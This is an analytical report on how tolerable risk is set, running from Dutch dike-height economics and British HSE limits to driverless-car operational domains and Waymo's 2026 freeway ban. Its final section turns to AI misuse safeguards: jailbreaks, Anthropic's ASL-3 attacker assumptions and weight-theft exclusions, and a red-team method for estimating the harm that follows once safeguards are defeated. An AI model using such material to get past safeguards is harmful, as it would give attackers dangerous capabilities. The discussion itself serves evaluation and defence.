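On 1 February 1953 a North Sea storm broke the dikes of the south-western Netherlands in 67 places. The flood killed more than 1,800 people, covered over 150,000 hectares and caused losses of 1.5 to 2 billion guilders. The government quickly appointed the Delta Committee, a group of hydraulic engineers, to prevent another such disaster.

Dutch engineers had traditionally built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record, as TEPCO did at Fukushima in 1966. In 1939 an engineer named Wemelsfelder gave them a reason to change this when he counted how often high tides at Hook of Holland, on the coast near Rotterdam, exceeded each height. He found that each equal increase in height made tides rarer by the same proportion, with no sign of an upper limit. Any dike therefore has some chance of letting the sea over, and somebody has to decide what chance is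 low enough.

The Delta Committee asked mathematicians in Amsterdam how high the dikes should be. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, van Dantzig (1956) proposed choosing the height that minimises the combined cost of the dike and the remaining flood damage.

### The best height

Let p be the yearly chance that the sea overtops the present dike. Raising the dike by X metres cuts that chance to p e^(−αX), where α measures how quickly high water becomes rarer with height. Van Dantzig assumed that a flood destroys everything behind the dike, worth V. The expected loss is then p e^(−αX) V a year, and adding up all future years at a discount rate of δ gives p e^(−αX) V / δ. Each extra metre of dike costs k. Leaving out fixed costs, which don't depend on X, the total to minimise is

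kX + pV e^(−αX) / δ

The total is lowest when one more centimetre of dike costs exactly as much as the damage it prevents. This happens at

X* = (1/α) ln(αpV / (δk))

For his cautious figures, Van Dantzig started from a dike that can hold back a sea level of 4.25 m and has a 0.0038 chance of flooding each year, or about 1 in 260. He took α as 2.6 per metre, so every 27 cm of extra height halves the chance. The land and goods behind the dike were worth 10 billion guilders, and raising the dike cost 42 million guilders per metre. For δ he used 2%, the interest rate minus the rate at which wealth grows.

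With these numbers αpV/(δk) is about 118 and X* is 1.83 m, so the dike should hold back 6.08 m of water. Raising it costs 77 million guilders and leaves an expected loss of 16 million, compared with 1.9 billion if it isn't raised. Van Dantzig's full model also allowed for dikes sinking relative to the sea, and doubled V to cover losses that are hard to price. It gave 6.73 m. He thought using the cautious value of every input at once was too pessimistic, and settled on roughly 6 m as safe enough.

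At the best height, the remaining chance of a flood is δk/(αV), here about 1 in 31,000 a year, which does not depend on the present chance p. If the sea rises, the dike has to be higher, but the flood risk worth tolerating stays the same. The size of the shift and the tolerated failure rate are therefore separate here, though people often treat them as one choice. Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues (2014) found much the same with a more elaborate model in *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*. Faster sea-level rise made their recommended standards far more expensive to meet but hardly changed the standards themselves.

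### Too low or too high

Doubling the value at risk adds only ln(2)/α, or 0.27 m, to the best dike height. If one official values a region at 10 billion guilders and another at 20 billion, the heights they calculate will differ by only that amount.

Mistakes about the height matter more, and building too low costs more than building too high by the same amount. If the dike is d metres above its best height (negative d means below), the extra cost is k[d + (e^(−αd) − 1)/α].

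| Error in height | Extra cost | In guilders, with k at 42 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m too low | 3.8k | 159 million |
| 0.5 m too low | 0.53k | 22 million |
| 0.5 m too high | 0.22k | 9 million |
| 1 m too high | 0.64k | 27 million |
| 2 m too high | 1.6k | 68 million |

Building a dike a metre too low adds almost six times as much to the expected cost as building it a metre too high, so a planner who is unsure should err on the high side. Suppose doubts about p and V make the best height equally likely to be a metre above or a metre below the planner's central estimate. The expected cost is then lowest about 0.74 m above that estimate, and even a margin of 2 m would be better than none. But past a certain height, each further metre costs 42 million guilders and prevents almost no flood damage.

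This argument depends on a steep α, meaning that a slightly higher dike cuts the risk sharply. It would also favour generous margins in an AI safety case if a little more testing or a slightly stronger safeguard cut the risk as sharply. But AI developers have no equivalent of tide records from which to estimate the slope.

### Inputs that somebody has to choose

Even for the sea, α is hard to estimate. Van Dantzig had reliable tide records only from 1888, or about 65 years, so the 1-in-260 chance for the existing dike was already an extrapolation. The highest floods also tended to lie above Wemelsfelder's line. When van Dantzig's colleagues looked only at storms that had followed similar paths, the extra height needed to halve the chance of a flood rose from 21 to 25 cm. Using only those storms adds about 23 cm to the best dike height.

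A larger error in α would matter far more. If α were 1.3 instead of 2.6, the best increase in height would be 3.13 m instead of 1.83 m. A planner who thought the two values equally likely should add 2.65 m, which is closer to 3.13 m because most of the expected damage comes from the case where the sea is more dangerous.

Van Dantzig admitted that nobody had grounds to assume the line would hold in the long run. He therefore looked for a height that would be sufficient even in the most unfavourable realistic circumstances, which is a form of Wald's minimax rule. Specialists used their own judgement to set the range of realistic values, much as an analyst chooses a statistical radius.

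The discount rate δ is also a judgement. Forecasts at the time put interest at 3.5 to 4.5% and growth at 1.5 to 2.5%, so δ could have been anywhere from 1% to 3%, and the best height is 42 cm greater at 1% than at 3%. Van Dantzig found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend so heavily on the interest rate at a haphazardly chosen moment.

He had the most trouble accounting for human lives. He tried doubling the material losses to cover them. He calculated that this came to about 100,000 guilders for each person killed in 1953, though his own totals imply closer to a million, and he thought it was far more than anyone would accept as a general norm. Yet a sum people would accept hardly changes the height of the dike. At 100,000 guilders each, 1,800 deaths would add about a tenth to the losses of 1953, which would justify raising the dike by 4 cm.

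Van Dantzig also doubted that expected cost was the right quantity to minimise. A country doesn't face enough comparable disasters for its losses to average out, and a very large flood might leave it without the means to recover. Most people would also rather spend a million guilders on dikes than lose a million in a flood. He proposed to account for loss of life and these other concerns by multiplying V by a single factor, which the authorities would have to choose. "This factor cannot be determined on mathematical, statistical, or economic grounds," he wrote. He added that part of the decision "already hides itself" in the choice of the other constants, which is close to the point Douglas later made about rat livers.

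### Parliament and the standards

The authorities set legal flood standards for the coast in the Delta Act of 1958, following the Delta Committee's advice. The most important coastal areas got a standard of 1 in 10,000 a year, about three times the risk that van Dantzig's cautious figures support. Areas along the upper Rhine and Meuse later got a standard of 1 in 1,250 a year.

Under this system, engineers can revise their forecasts without reopening the political question. In 1995 the rivers rose to the top of the dikes, and more than 250,000 people had to leave their homes. Engineers concluded that extreme river flows were more frequent than they had believed. The government then planned works costing an estimated 2.2 billion euros to meet the existing standards.

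The standards became outdated. By the 2000s the Dutch economy was about five times as large as in 1953, and the population had almost doubled. With V five times as large and the other inputs unchanged, van Dantzig's rule requires a fifth of the flood probability and dikes 62 cm higher. But his maintenance plan only restored the dikes to the same flood probability each time. Partly for this reason, Eijgenraam called the solution "both incomplete and wrong" in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*. In *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, he argued that in a growing economy the expected yearly loss should stay within a fixed range, so the probability of a flood should fall as people become richer.

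In 2008 a second Delta Committee recommended making every standard at least ten times stricter, at an estimated cost of 11.5 billion euros. The government had also commissioned a cost-benefit analysis, and Eijgenraam and colleagues report that it supported stricter standards in only three regions: parts of the Rhine and Meuse area, southern Flevoland and some areas near Rotterdam. Improving those would cost 3.7 billion euros, 7.8 billion less than the committee's plan. The committee's advice had not become law, so this saving did not reduce an existing budget. The case for the cheaper plan is still strong, because its investments would return at least 5.5% in their first year, compared with about 1% on average for the rest of the committee's plan.

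Much of the difference came from looking at each area separately. Kind (2014) notes that an earlier study had found the river standards efficient on average, but according to Eijgenraam and colleagues they were probably too low in half of the areas. The old standards roughly followed the height of the land relative to the sea. The depth of the floodwater matters more, and it would often be greater along the rivers than on the coast.

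The researchers consulted the provinces and the water boards (regional water authorities). Another team surveyed people in flood-prone areas, whose answers implied a value of about 6 million euros for preventing one flood death, compared with 2.5 million for a road death. The survey gave the public a direct say in the factor van Dantzig had left to the authorities. In April 2012 parliament voted unanimously to ask for new standards, citing the three regions, provided that a cost-benefit analysis justified the work. The chairman of the second Delta Committee later accepted the conclusions too.

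The government and the water boards spend about 1.5 billion euros a year on flood protection. Two-thirds of the population lives in areas at risk, so many of the people who pay for the safety margin are also protected by it. By contrast, the owners of an American nuclear plant pay for its guards, while much of the danger falls on people who live nearby.

Some critics objected that standards based on cost would be unfair. Van Dantzig's formula sets a village's acceptable flood risk at a hundred times a city's if their dikes are equally expensive but the village contains a hundredth of the wealth, for example 1 in 100 a year instead of 1 in 10,000. These critics wanted the standards to be based mainly on the risk of death. Eijgenraam and colleagues replied that estimates of that risk were much less robust, and that only a cost-benefit analysis could show openly what the public would get for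 its money.

The politicians accepted the analysis but did not rely on it to decide what was fair. The state secretary responsible for water asked for a minimum level of protection everywhere. Under the standards in force since 2017, no one behind the main defences should have a yearly chance of dying in a flood above 1 in 100,000. If a flood would kill 1% of the people in the village, its dike must now keep the yearly chance of flooding below 1 in 1,000, whatever the property is worth.

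Another objection is that the calculated standards look more precise than they are. Eijgenraam and colleagues drew 10,000 combinations of uncertain inputs and found that a standard of 1 in 2,000 could reasonably have been anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. This was the 80% range, and the 90% range was about twice as wide. They answered that the proportions between areas stayed stable, so the analysis could still show where to spend money first. The range is also less alarming as a difference in dike height, because with van Dantzig's α, a fivefold difference in flood risk corresponds to 62 cm.

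### Britain's limits on tolerable risk

In Great Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, starts with limits on the risk to each person and then considers costs. Its approach grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant. The inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, wrote that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and recommended that HSE publish guidelines on which levels were tolerable. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). It invited comments, published them all, and issued a revised version in 1992 after a second nuclear inquiry had examined the document. The revision describes final judgements about tolerable risk as not for experts alone but "for the people who have to bear the risks".

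HSE distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People who tolerate a risk live with it for the sake of some benefit, but expect someone to control it and keep reducing it where possible. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, extended the approach to other industries and suggested these limits for the yearly risk of death:

- Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, a risk is normally unacceptable, whatever the benefits.
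- Below 1 in a million, it is "broadly acceptable", and regulators usually ask for nothing more unless a further precaution is reasonably practicable.
- In between, companies must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

In practice, companies in the middle range have had to keep adding precautions until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This requirement works like van Dantzig's factor. If Dutch planners had to spend up to ten times the value of the damage they prevented, V would in effect be ten times as large and the dike 89 cm higher.

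HSE combined the two methods because it saw faults in each. Individual limits alone can force regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases at great expense, while cost-benefit analysis alone sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person. The Dutch created a similar combination when they added basic protection, which set a limit ten times stricter than HSE's limit for the public.

HSE also says that an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people should be no more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this limit on a cluster of plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, whose risks ministers judged just tolerable after improvements and a debate in Parliament. By this measure, the Dutch river standard of 1 in 1,250 would be intolerable wherever a flood could kill 50 people. But HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam.

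One weakness is that the upper limits, as HSE itself says, "rarely bite". Around 2000, the yearly risk of death at work was about 1 in 13,000 in farming and 1 in 15,000 in mining, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Public concern often matters more. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure activities, although few people had died in them. HSE treats this as a legitimate expression of society's expectations, and people have reasons to care about more than the number of deaths. But van Dantzig had noticed that governments spent very large sums per life on dangers that caught the public imagination and refused small sums elsewhere. A system that follows public concern can easily repeat that pattern.

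The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), commissioned by the British government, makes the opposite complaint about the lower limit, calling some of the resulting nuclear targets overconservative. Regulators assume that radiation adds a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, however small the dose, so a one-in-a-million risk corresponds to 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in Britain receives 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

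Defenders of the target reply that it only tells inspectors when to stop asking for more, and does not bind companies. The taskforce answers that companies and regulators both treat it as a goal. It also points out that regulators tightened the dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, while their estimates of the danger had barely changed. The Dutch had the opposite problem, as their standards stayed the same for decades while the damage a flood could do kept growing. Limits of either kind need a scheduled review and someone responsible for carrying it out.

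The taskforce wants the government to take that responsibility for nuclear power, because the limits express how society values the benefits and risks. It criticises ministers for failing to give a clear answer and leaving regulators to decide. The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026. 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026), an analysis by a barristers' chambers, considers how far the reforms might reduce regulators' independence.

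Ministers can set a general limit without interfering in the decision on any particular plant, as the Dutch parliament does for dikes. The harder problem is that ministers have an interest in where the limit is set. The taskforce asks them to consider the demand for nuclear power when they define tolerable risk, and a government that wants reactors quickly has a reason to tolerate more risk.

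## Driverless cars and the conditions they are declared safe for

The manufacturer of a driverless car chooses the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it declares the car able to drive, and a regulator can approve, refuse or narrow them. These conditions are called the car's operational design domain. The domain serves much the same purpose as a nuclear plant's design basis, but a car company can keep its cars out of the snow, whereas TEPCO could not keep large tsunamis away from its plant.

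In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve the domain. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has expanded its territory through these approvals. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported that its permit used to cover the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north, and mainly the city of Los Angeles in the south. A map on the California Public Utilities Commission's website shows the larger northern domain that the DMV approved on 21 November 2025.

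A car also needs a plan for leaving its domain, such as when fog comes down. If someone is at the wheel, the car can ask them to take over. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane, that person normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts to stop by itself. A driverless taxi must stop somewhere safe without help, which engineers call reaching a minimal risk condition. Stopping can also cause trouble. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, mentions videos of Waymo cars that halted at intersections during a power cut.

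### Knowing where the domain ends

A safety case for a driverless car makes claims only about driving inside the domain. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, conclude that something must therefore monitor the car in use and detect when it leaves the domain. They give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe, for which a Chinese sign is outside the domain. The detector can also fail inside the domain, because it may have been trained on too few examples of a rare European sign to recognise it.

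It is hard for a car to detect that it has left the conditions it was declared safe for, because it may use the same cameras and software to check its surroundings and to drive. If it does not recognise a row of cones as a road closure, it will not detect that it has left those conditions.

Experts usually write the domain early in development. They can often give a sensible range for each condition but struggle with combinations. For example, a safe landing speed for an aircraft depends on both weather and visibility. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the domain from recorded conditions instead.

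Their method places a bell-shaped curve around each recorded condition. The curve's height is 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance. A new condition x gets a score that combines the heights of all the curves at that point:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x))…(1 − α_N(x))

If two recordings each contribute 0.5 and the rest contribute nothing, the score is 0.75. The condition is inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. When the data include conditions known to be outside the domain, the method narrows the curves until those conditions score well below the threshold. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on a real aviation problem.

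The same data always produce the same domain, so a regulator can check it more easily than a list experts drew up in a meeting. But people still make some of the important choices, such as which recordings count as inside the domain and how often the threshold may wrongly exclude a valid condition. The method also discards repeated recordings when it draws the boundary, so a condition the system met once counts as much as one it met a thousand times. The boundary shows which conditions resemble the recorded ones, but not how reliably the system handles them.

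Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the domain into situations and estimate a separate failure rate for each. For example, rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight situations. They applied this to software that detects people and objects in driving footage, and found weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall failure rate had hidden. The drawback is that the number of situations doubles with each yes-or-no condition, so ten conditions give 1,024. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 failure-free tests, so doing it separately in every situation would take about three million.

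### Which crashes a car must avoid

The domain limits where and when a car drives. No car can avoid every crash there, so somebody must also decide how sudden an event it has to cope with. A UN proposal asked that automated cars cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To make this phrase measurable, *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) simulated a skilled and attentive driver in three kinds of scenario, such as a car ahead braking, and estimated how often even that driver would crash. It left open whether the simulated driver was realistic enough.

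Regulation 157 at first covered only motorway driving below 60 km/h without lane changes, according to *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023). Later amendments allowed lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h. When another vehicle cuts in ahead, the automated car must avoid any collision that a model driver could avoid. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes this driver as one who reacts in 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

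Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when another vehicle cuts in at 40 km/h. The gap between them closes at 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second. It shrinks by 1.9 m during the reaction time and by another 2.6 m while the brakes remove the difference in speed. The rule therefore requires the car to avoid a collision if the other vehicle leaves a gap of more than about 4.5 m, but not if it leaves only 4 m.

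This limit depends largely on the reaction time. An appendix to the regulation also describes a careful and competent human driver, who needs 0.75 seconds to start braking after recognising a danger. With that reaction time and everything else unchanged, the limit would be 6.7 m, and a car could hit a vehicle that cut in 5 or 6 m ahead without breaking the rule. The appendix does give its human driver some advantages, including stronger brakes that slow the car at up to 7.59 metres per second squared. Officials chose the values in both models, and so decided which crashes to blame on the car.

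They also chose when timing begins. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) criticised a similar formula in draft European rules because it applied only once the other vehicle was more than 30 cm into the lane. The paper called this limit arbitrary because the rule would not cover the many everyday dangers that never meet it.

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

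The UN is moving toward a similar approach. In January 2026 one of its working parties approved a draft regulation that covers automated driving much more broadly than Regulation 157, and sent it to the parent body for a vote in June. The draft requires manufacturers to write a safety case, run a safety management system, and monitor and report on how their vehicles perform in use. It also compares the vehicles with a competent and careful human driver.

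Crash statistics are a poor way to check this standard. Waymo explains that it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. It compares its cars with such a driver in simulations, but with all human drivers in its crash statistics. If sober, attentive drivers had half as many crashes per mile as the average, a car with 82% fewer crashes than average would have only 64% fewer than those drivers.

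### How many miles would be enough

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−1.09n/100,000,000), which falls to 5% when n is about 275 million. This is the rule of three again, applied to miles instead of tests. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

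The 275 million miles must be free of deaths, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Injuries are much more common, so a company can estimate their rate sooner. Kalra and Paddock found that about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

California asks for far less driving before it lets a company carry passengers. Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* that light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. Driving 50,000 miles without causing an injury would rule out only rates above 60 injury crashes per million miles, about 16 times the human average in the cities where Waymo operates. The mileage can therefore show little more than the absence of glaring faults, so the DMV has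 to rely on other evidence. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the 2026 rules also include tougher criteria for judging whether a car is ready.

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that every mile, past or future, carries the same risk. As with the AI agent and its deletion requests, this assumption fails if the mix of situations changes. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) gives the example of an aircraft system that warns pilots about no-entry signs at airports. Pai halves the system's permitted failure rate because aircraft pass an average of two signs per flight. For aircraft that passed four, the rate would have to be halved again.

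Suppose all the deaths involving a company's fleet of cars happen on one type of road, which will be ten times as common in future driving as in the driving record. The company then needs 2.75 billion miles instead of 275 million. If the record contains no driving on that type of road, no number of miles is enough.

The cars' software changes too. Waymo combines miles from all its releases because separating them by release would leave too few to analyse. The combined miles are a reasonable measure of how its cars have performed so far, but they are weaker evidence about a new release.

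### Waymo's freeways

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had travelled 271 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo still considers this too little to judge deaths separately, but its results on injuries are much clearer. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, though the institute's president said the cars were safer "on a limited scale".

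Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones. A passenger quoted by SFist (2026) wrote that the car sped through cones and past construction trucks while police chased it. Waymo stopped its freeway rides that month. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company said it had found room for improvement around such zones, and later returned to freeways, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

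On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesperson said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. Earlier restrictions and corrections had not solved the problem.

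Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. This is consistent with its good safety record, but that record could not settle the DMV's question. The DMV was trying to prevent an injury that had not happened yet, and crash statistics don't include cases where a car drives past a road crew at speed without hitting anyone.

The 82% figure also covers only ordinary streets, because Waymo has not driven far enough on freeways for a separate comparison. It averages results that vary widely by city and type of crash. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but 65% fewer in Los Angeles. It had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

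Adding freeways to the average might not have revealed a problem. Suppose 1% of Waymo's miles had been on freeways, and its cars had caused injury crashes there at twice the human rate for ordinary streets. The overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 80%. For road workers, the more useful measure is how often a car enters a closure when it comes across one. More than a dozen incursions would be a poor record if the cars had met a hundred closures, but much better if they had met a hundred thousand.

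Driverless cars can also repeat each other's mistakes. Pai notes that a model which has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input. Two cars never see exactly the same scene, but cars running the same software may well misread the same cones. A human driver who enters a closure by mistake usually doesn't make the next driver more likely to do it, but when three Waymo cars enter the same closure, the cause is probably something they share.

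### Who redrew the domain

Waymo and the DMV have both changed the domain. Waymo had sought the wider territory and the DMV had approved it. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May, and the DMV ordered them stopped in California in November. The order covers Waymo's permits for both carrying passengers and testing without a driver (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist in the car. The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists these three cities, the Bay Area and Los Angeles as the only places where Waymo had offered freeway rides.

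The DMV's order bars Waymo's cars from freeways, which can seem overconservative because most stretches have no road works on a given day and the cars may drive very well on them. The DMV could have banned the cars from construction zones alone. But a car has to recognise a construction zone to obey such a rule, and Waymo's cars had repeatedly failed to do that, even after a recall. A freeway is much easier to identify because it is marked on every map, so the cars could reliably follow the broader ban.

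Another solution is for someone outside the car to tell it where the boundary is. Under California's 2026 rules, officials can declare a temporary zone during an emergency that driverless cars must leave or stay out of, and companies that ignore it risk losing their permits. Road crews could report planned closures in a similar way, though the cars would then depend on the crews to report every closure correctly and on time.

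Under the order, Waymo loses business and its passengers have slower journeys, while road workers, who never agreed to share a closed lane with a driverless car, face less danger. This is a good reason for someone other than Waymo to have the final say. A company can weigh the risks to its own passengers, who may go elsewhere if they feel unsafe, but road workers have no such influence over it.

To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports that the DMV has given no timeline for its review. Someone will have to decide what "reliably" means. If it means entering fewer than one closure in a thousand, with 95% confidence, Waymo's cars would have to meet about 3,000 closures without entering any. That is far more manageable than driving 275 million miles, and would provide much better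 evidence about the danger that led to the ban. The 3,000 closures would also have to resemble those the cars will meet later, including the badly marked ones.

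## The attackers an AI model's misuse safeguards must resist

Attackers adapt to an AI model's safeguards, unlike the road closures a driverless car encounters, so the model's developer has to decide which attackers those safeguards must stop. Misuse safeguards include training the model to refuse, running separate AI classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and banning users who keep trying to get dangerous answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most forbidden requests in a field, such as biological weapons.

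A specification of the attacker's skill, money, time, access and goal defines who an AI model's safeguards must resist, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's design basis threat does for a nuclear plant. But AI developers have mostly written their own specifications, rather than having a regulator set them.

### Who Anthropic planned for

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because the company could not rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic's policy required the model to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

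According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the assumed attackers are individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) adds that they would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. The published version does not state a budget for them.

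Anthropic provisionally left out attackers who need only a short exchange with the model. It conceded that a novice might get a good plan quickly and then carry it out alone, but the biosecurity specialists it consulted, from Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere, thought most of the risk came from long projects with repeated questions. If an attacker needs dozens of good answers, a developer can tolerate an occasional harmful answer and concentrate on preventing universal jailbreaks, but if one afternoon is enough, even a jailbreak that works for a day is a serious failure.

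Anthropic also had to interpret the word "robust". It decided that it must place significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and said nobody could yet quantify the risk with confidence. It acknowledged that others might read the policy as covering unlikely paths too, but thought the benefit would not justify the burden. The policy set no minimum number of hours for test attacks and no pass mark. Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it, chose the attacker and judged that it had passed. It explained its interpretation openly, but outsiders cannot check its detailed threat models, which are secret for much the same reason as the NRC's list of weapons.

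A thief who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without any of these safeguards. Anthropic set a separate standard for weight theft, which covers criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately. It excludes both state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic's stated reason for excluding them is that testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

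That reasoning is sensible if the thief keeps the weights, but a state could leak them to people who do need the help. Anthropic thought this unlikely because the weights are hard to steal and it expected to notice if someone made the model widely available.

The same reasoning does not work for employees. On 14 May 2025, days before it activated the new protections, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders, rather than only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The term covers anyone who has access to the systems that process the weights, or can request it. These employees are probably the people best placed to steal the weights, and they could sell them to a terrorist group that the safeguards are supposed to resist. Anthropic does require a second person to approve each request for access, which should stop some thefts. But the company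 was able to narrow its own standard shortly before it had to meet it.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, proposed a common scale of five security levels, each defined by the attacker it can stop. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the first level as enough against amateurs and the third as enough against cybercrime syndicates or insiders. The fifth is for a company that a nation state has made a priority target. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, the researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which attackers could manage each.

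Anthropic's standard looks closest to the third level, apart from the insiders it excludes. The company described some of its more than 100 new security controls, but outsiders can't tell from that description whom the controls would stop, as they could, at least roughly, from a claim to have reached the third level.

The levels do not specify which attacker a company should plan for. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which extends the scale to research secrets, calls its framework "conditional rather than prescriptive". It describes the security needed against a given attacker and leaves the choice of attacker to the reader.

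### From hours of effort to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could turn a test of its safeguards into an estimate of harm. The attacker it considers has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The developer claims that releasing the model adds no more than a chosen amount, T, to the expected harm.

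The developer first asks experts for a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, meaning people paid to attack the system, then tries to get answers to them, and the developer records how many requests each member completes in a given number of hours. The developer tells members when it would have banned their accounts, because real bans would slow the test down. It then adds the time a novice would need to get a new account, as measured by a second red team.

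The next step is to convert hours into harm. Let p(t) be the chance that a novice succeeds after t hours of work with an unguarded model. If the safeguards take E hours to defeat, the novice has only t − E hours left for the real work, so the chance falls to p(t − E). The expected harm per year is

a × D × (average of p(t − E) over the time novices are willing to spend)

where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a success. The developer subtracts the harm expected if the model had never been released, and compares the result with T.

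Finally, the developer keeps testing after release. The red team looks for new jailbreaks, including those other people post online or sell. If the estimate is heading above T, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access to the model. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. The risk took three months to pass T because novices still needed time to do the work, so a one-month response was fast enough. But they call the one-month figure arbitrary, and the three-month figure depends on the example's made-up inputs. They leave open how to handle attacks that take only days.

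An example with invented numbers shows which inputs matter most. Suppose ten novices a year make an attempt, none could succeed without the model, and each success does $1 billion of damage. The time they keep trying after the first two weeks is exponentially distributed, with a mean of 200 hours. With an unguarded model, every 100 hours beyond the first two weeks adds one percentage point to the chance of success. The expected harm is 10 × 2% × $1 billion, or $200 million a year. Safeguards that take E hours to defeat multiply this by e^(−E/200).

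| Hours needed to defeat the safeguards | Yearly harm if novices persist for 200 hours | Yearly harm if novices persist for 400 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 million | $400 million |
| 50 | $156 million | $353 million |
| 500 | $16 million | $115 million |
| 1,000 | $1.3 million | $33 million |

If skilled red-teamers need 50 hours to evade the safeguards and novices are just as fast, the safeguards prevent only 22% of the harm. A developer can reasonably reply that novices would be much slower. If novices need ten times as long, the safeguards prevent 92% of the harm, but someone has to justify the factor of ten.

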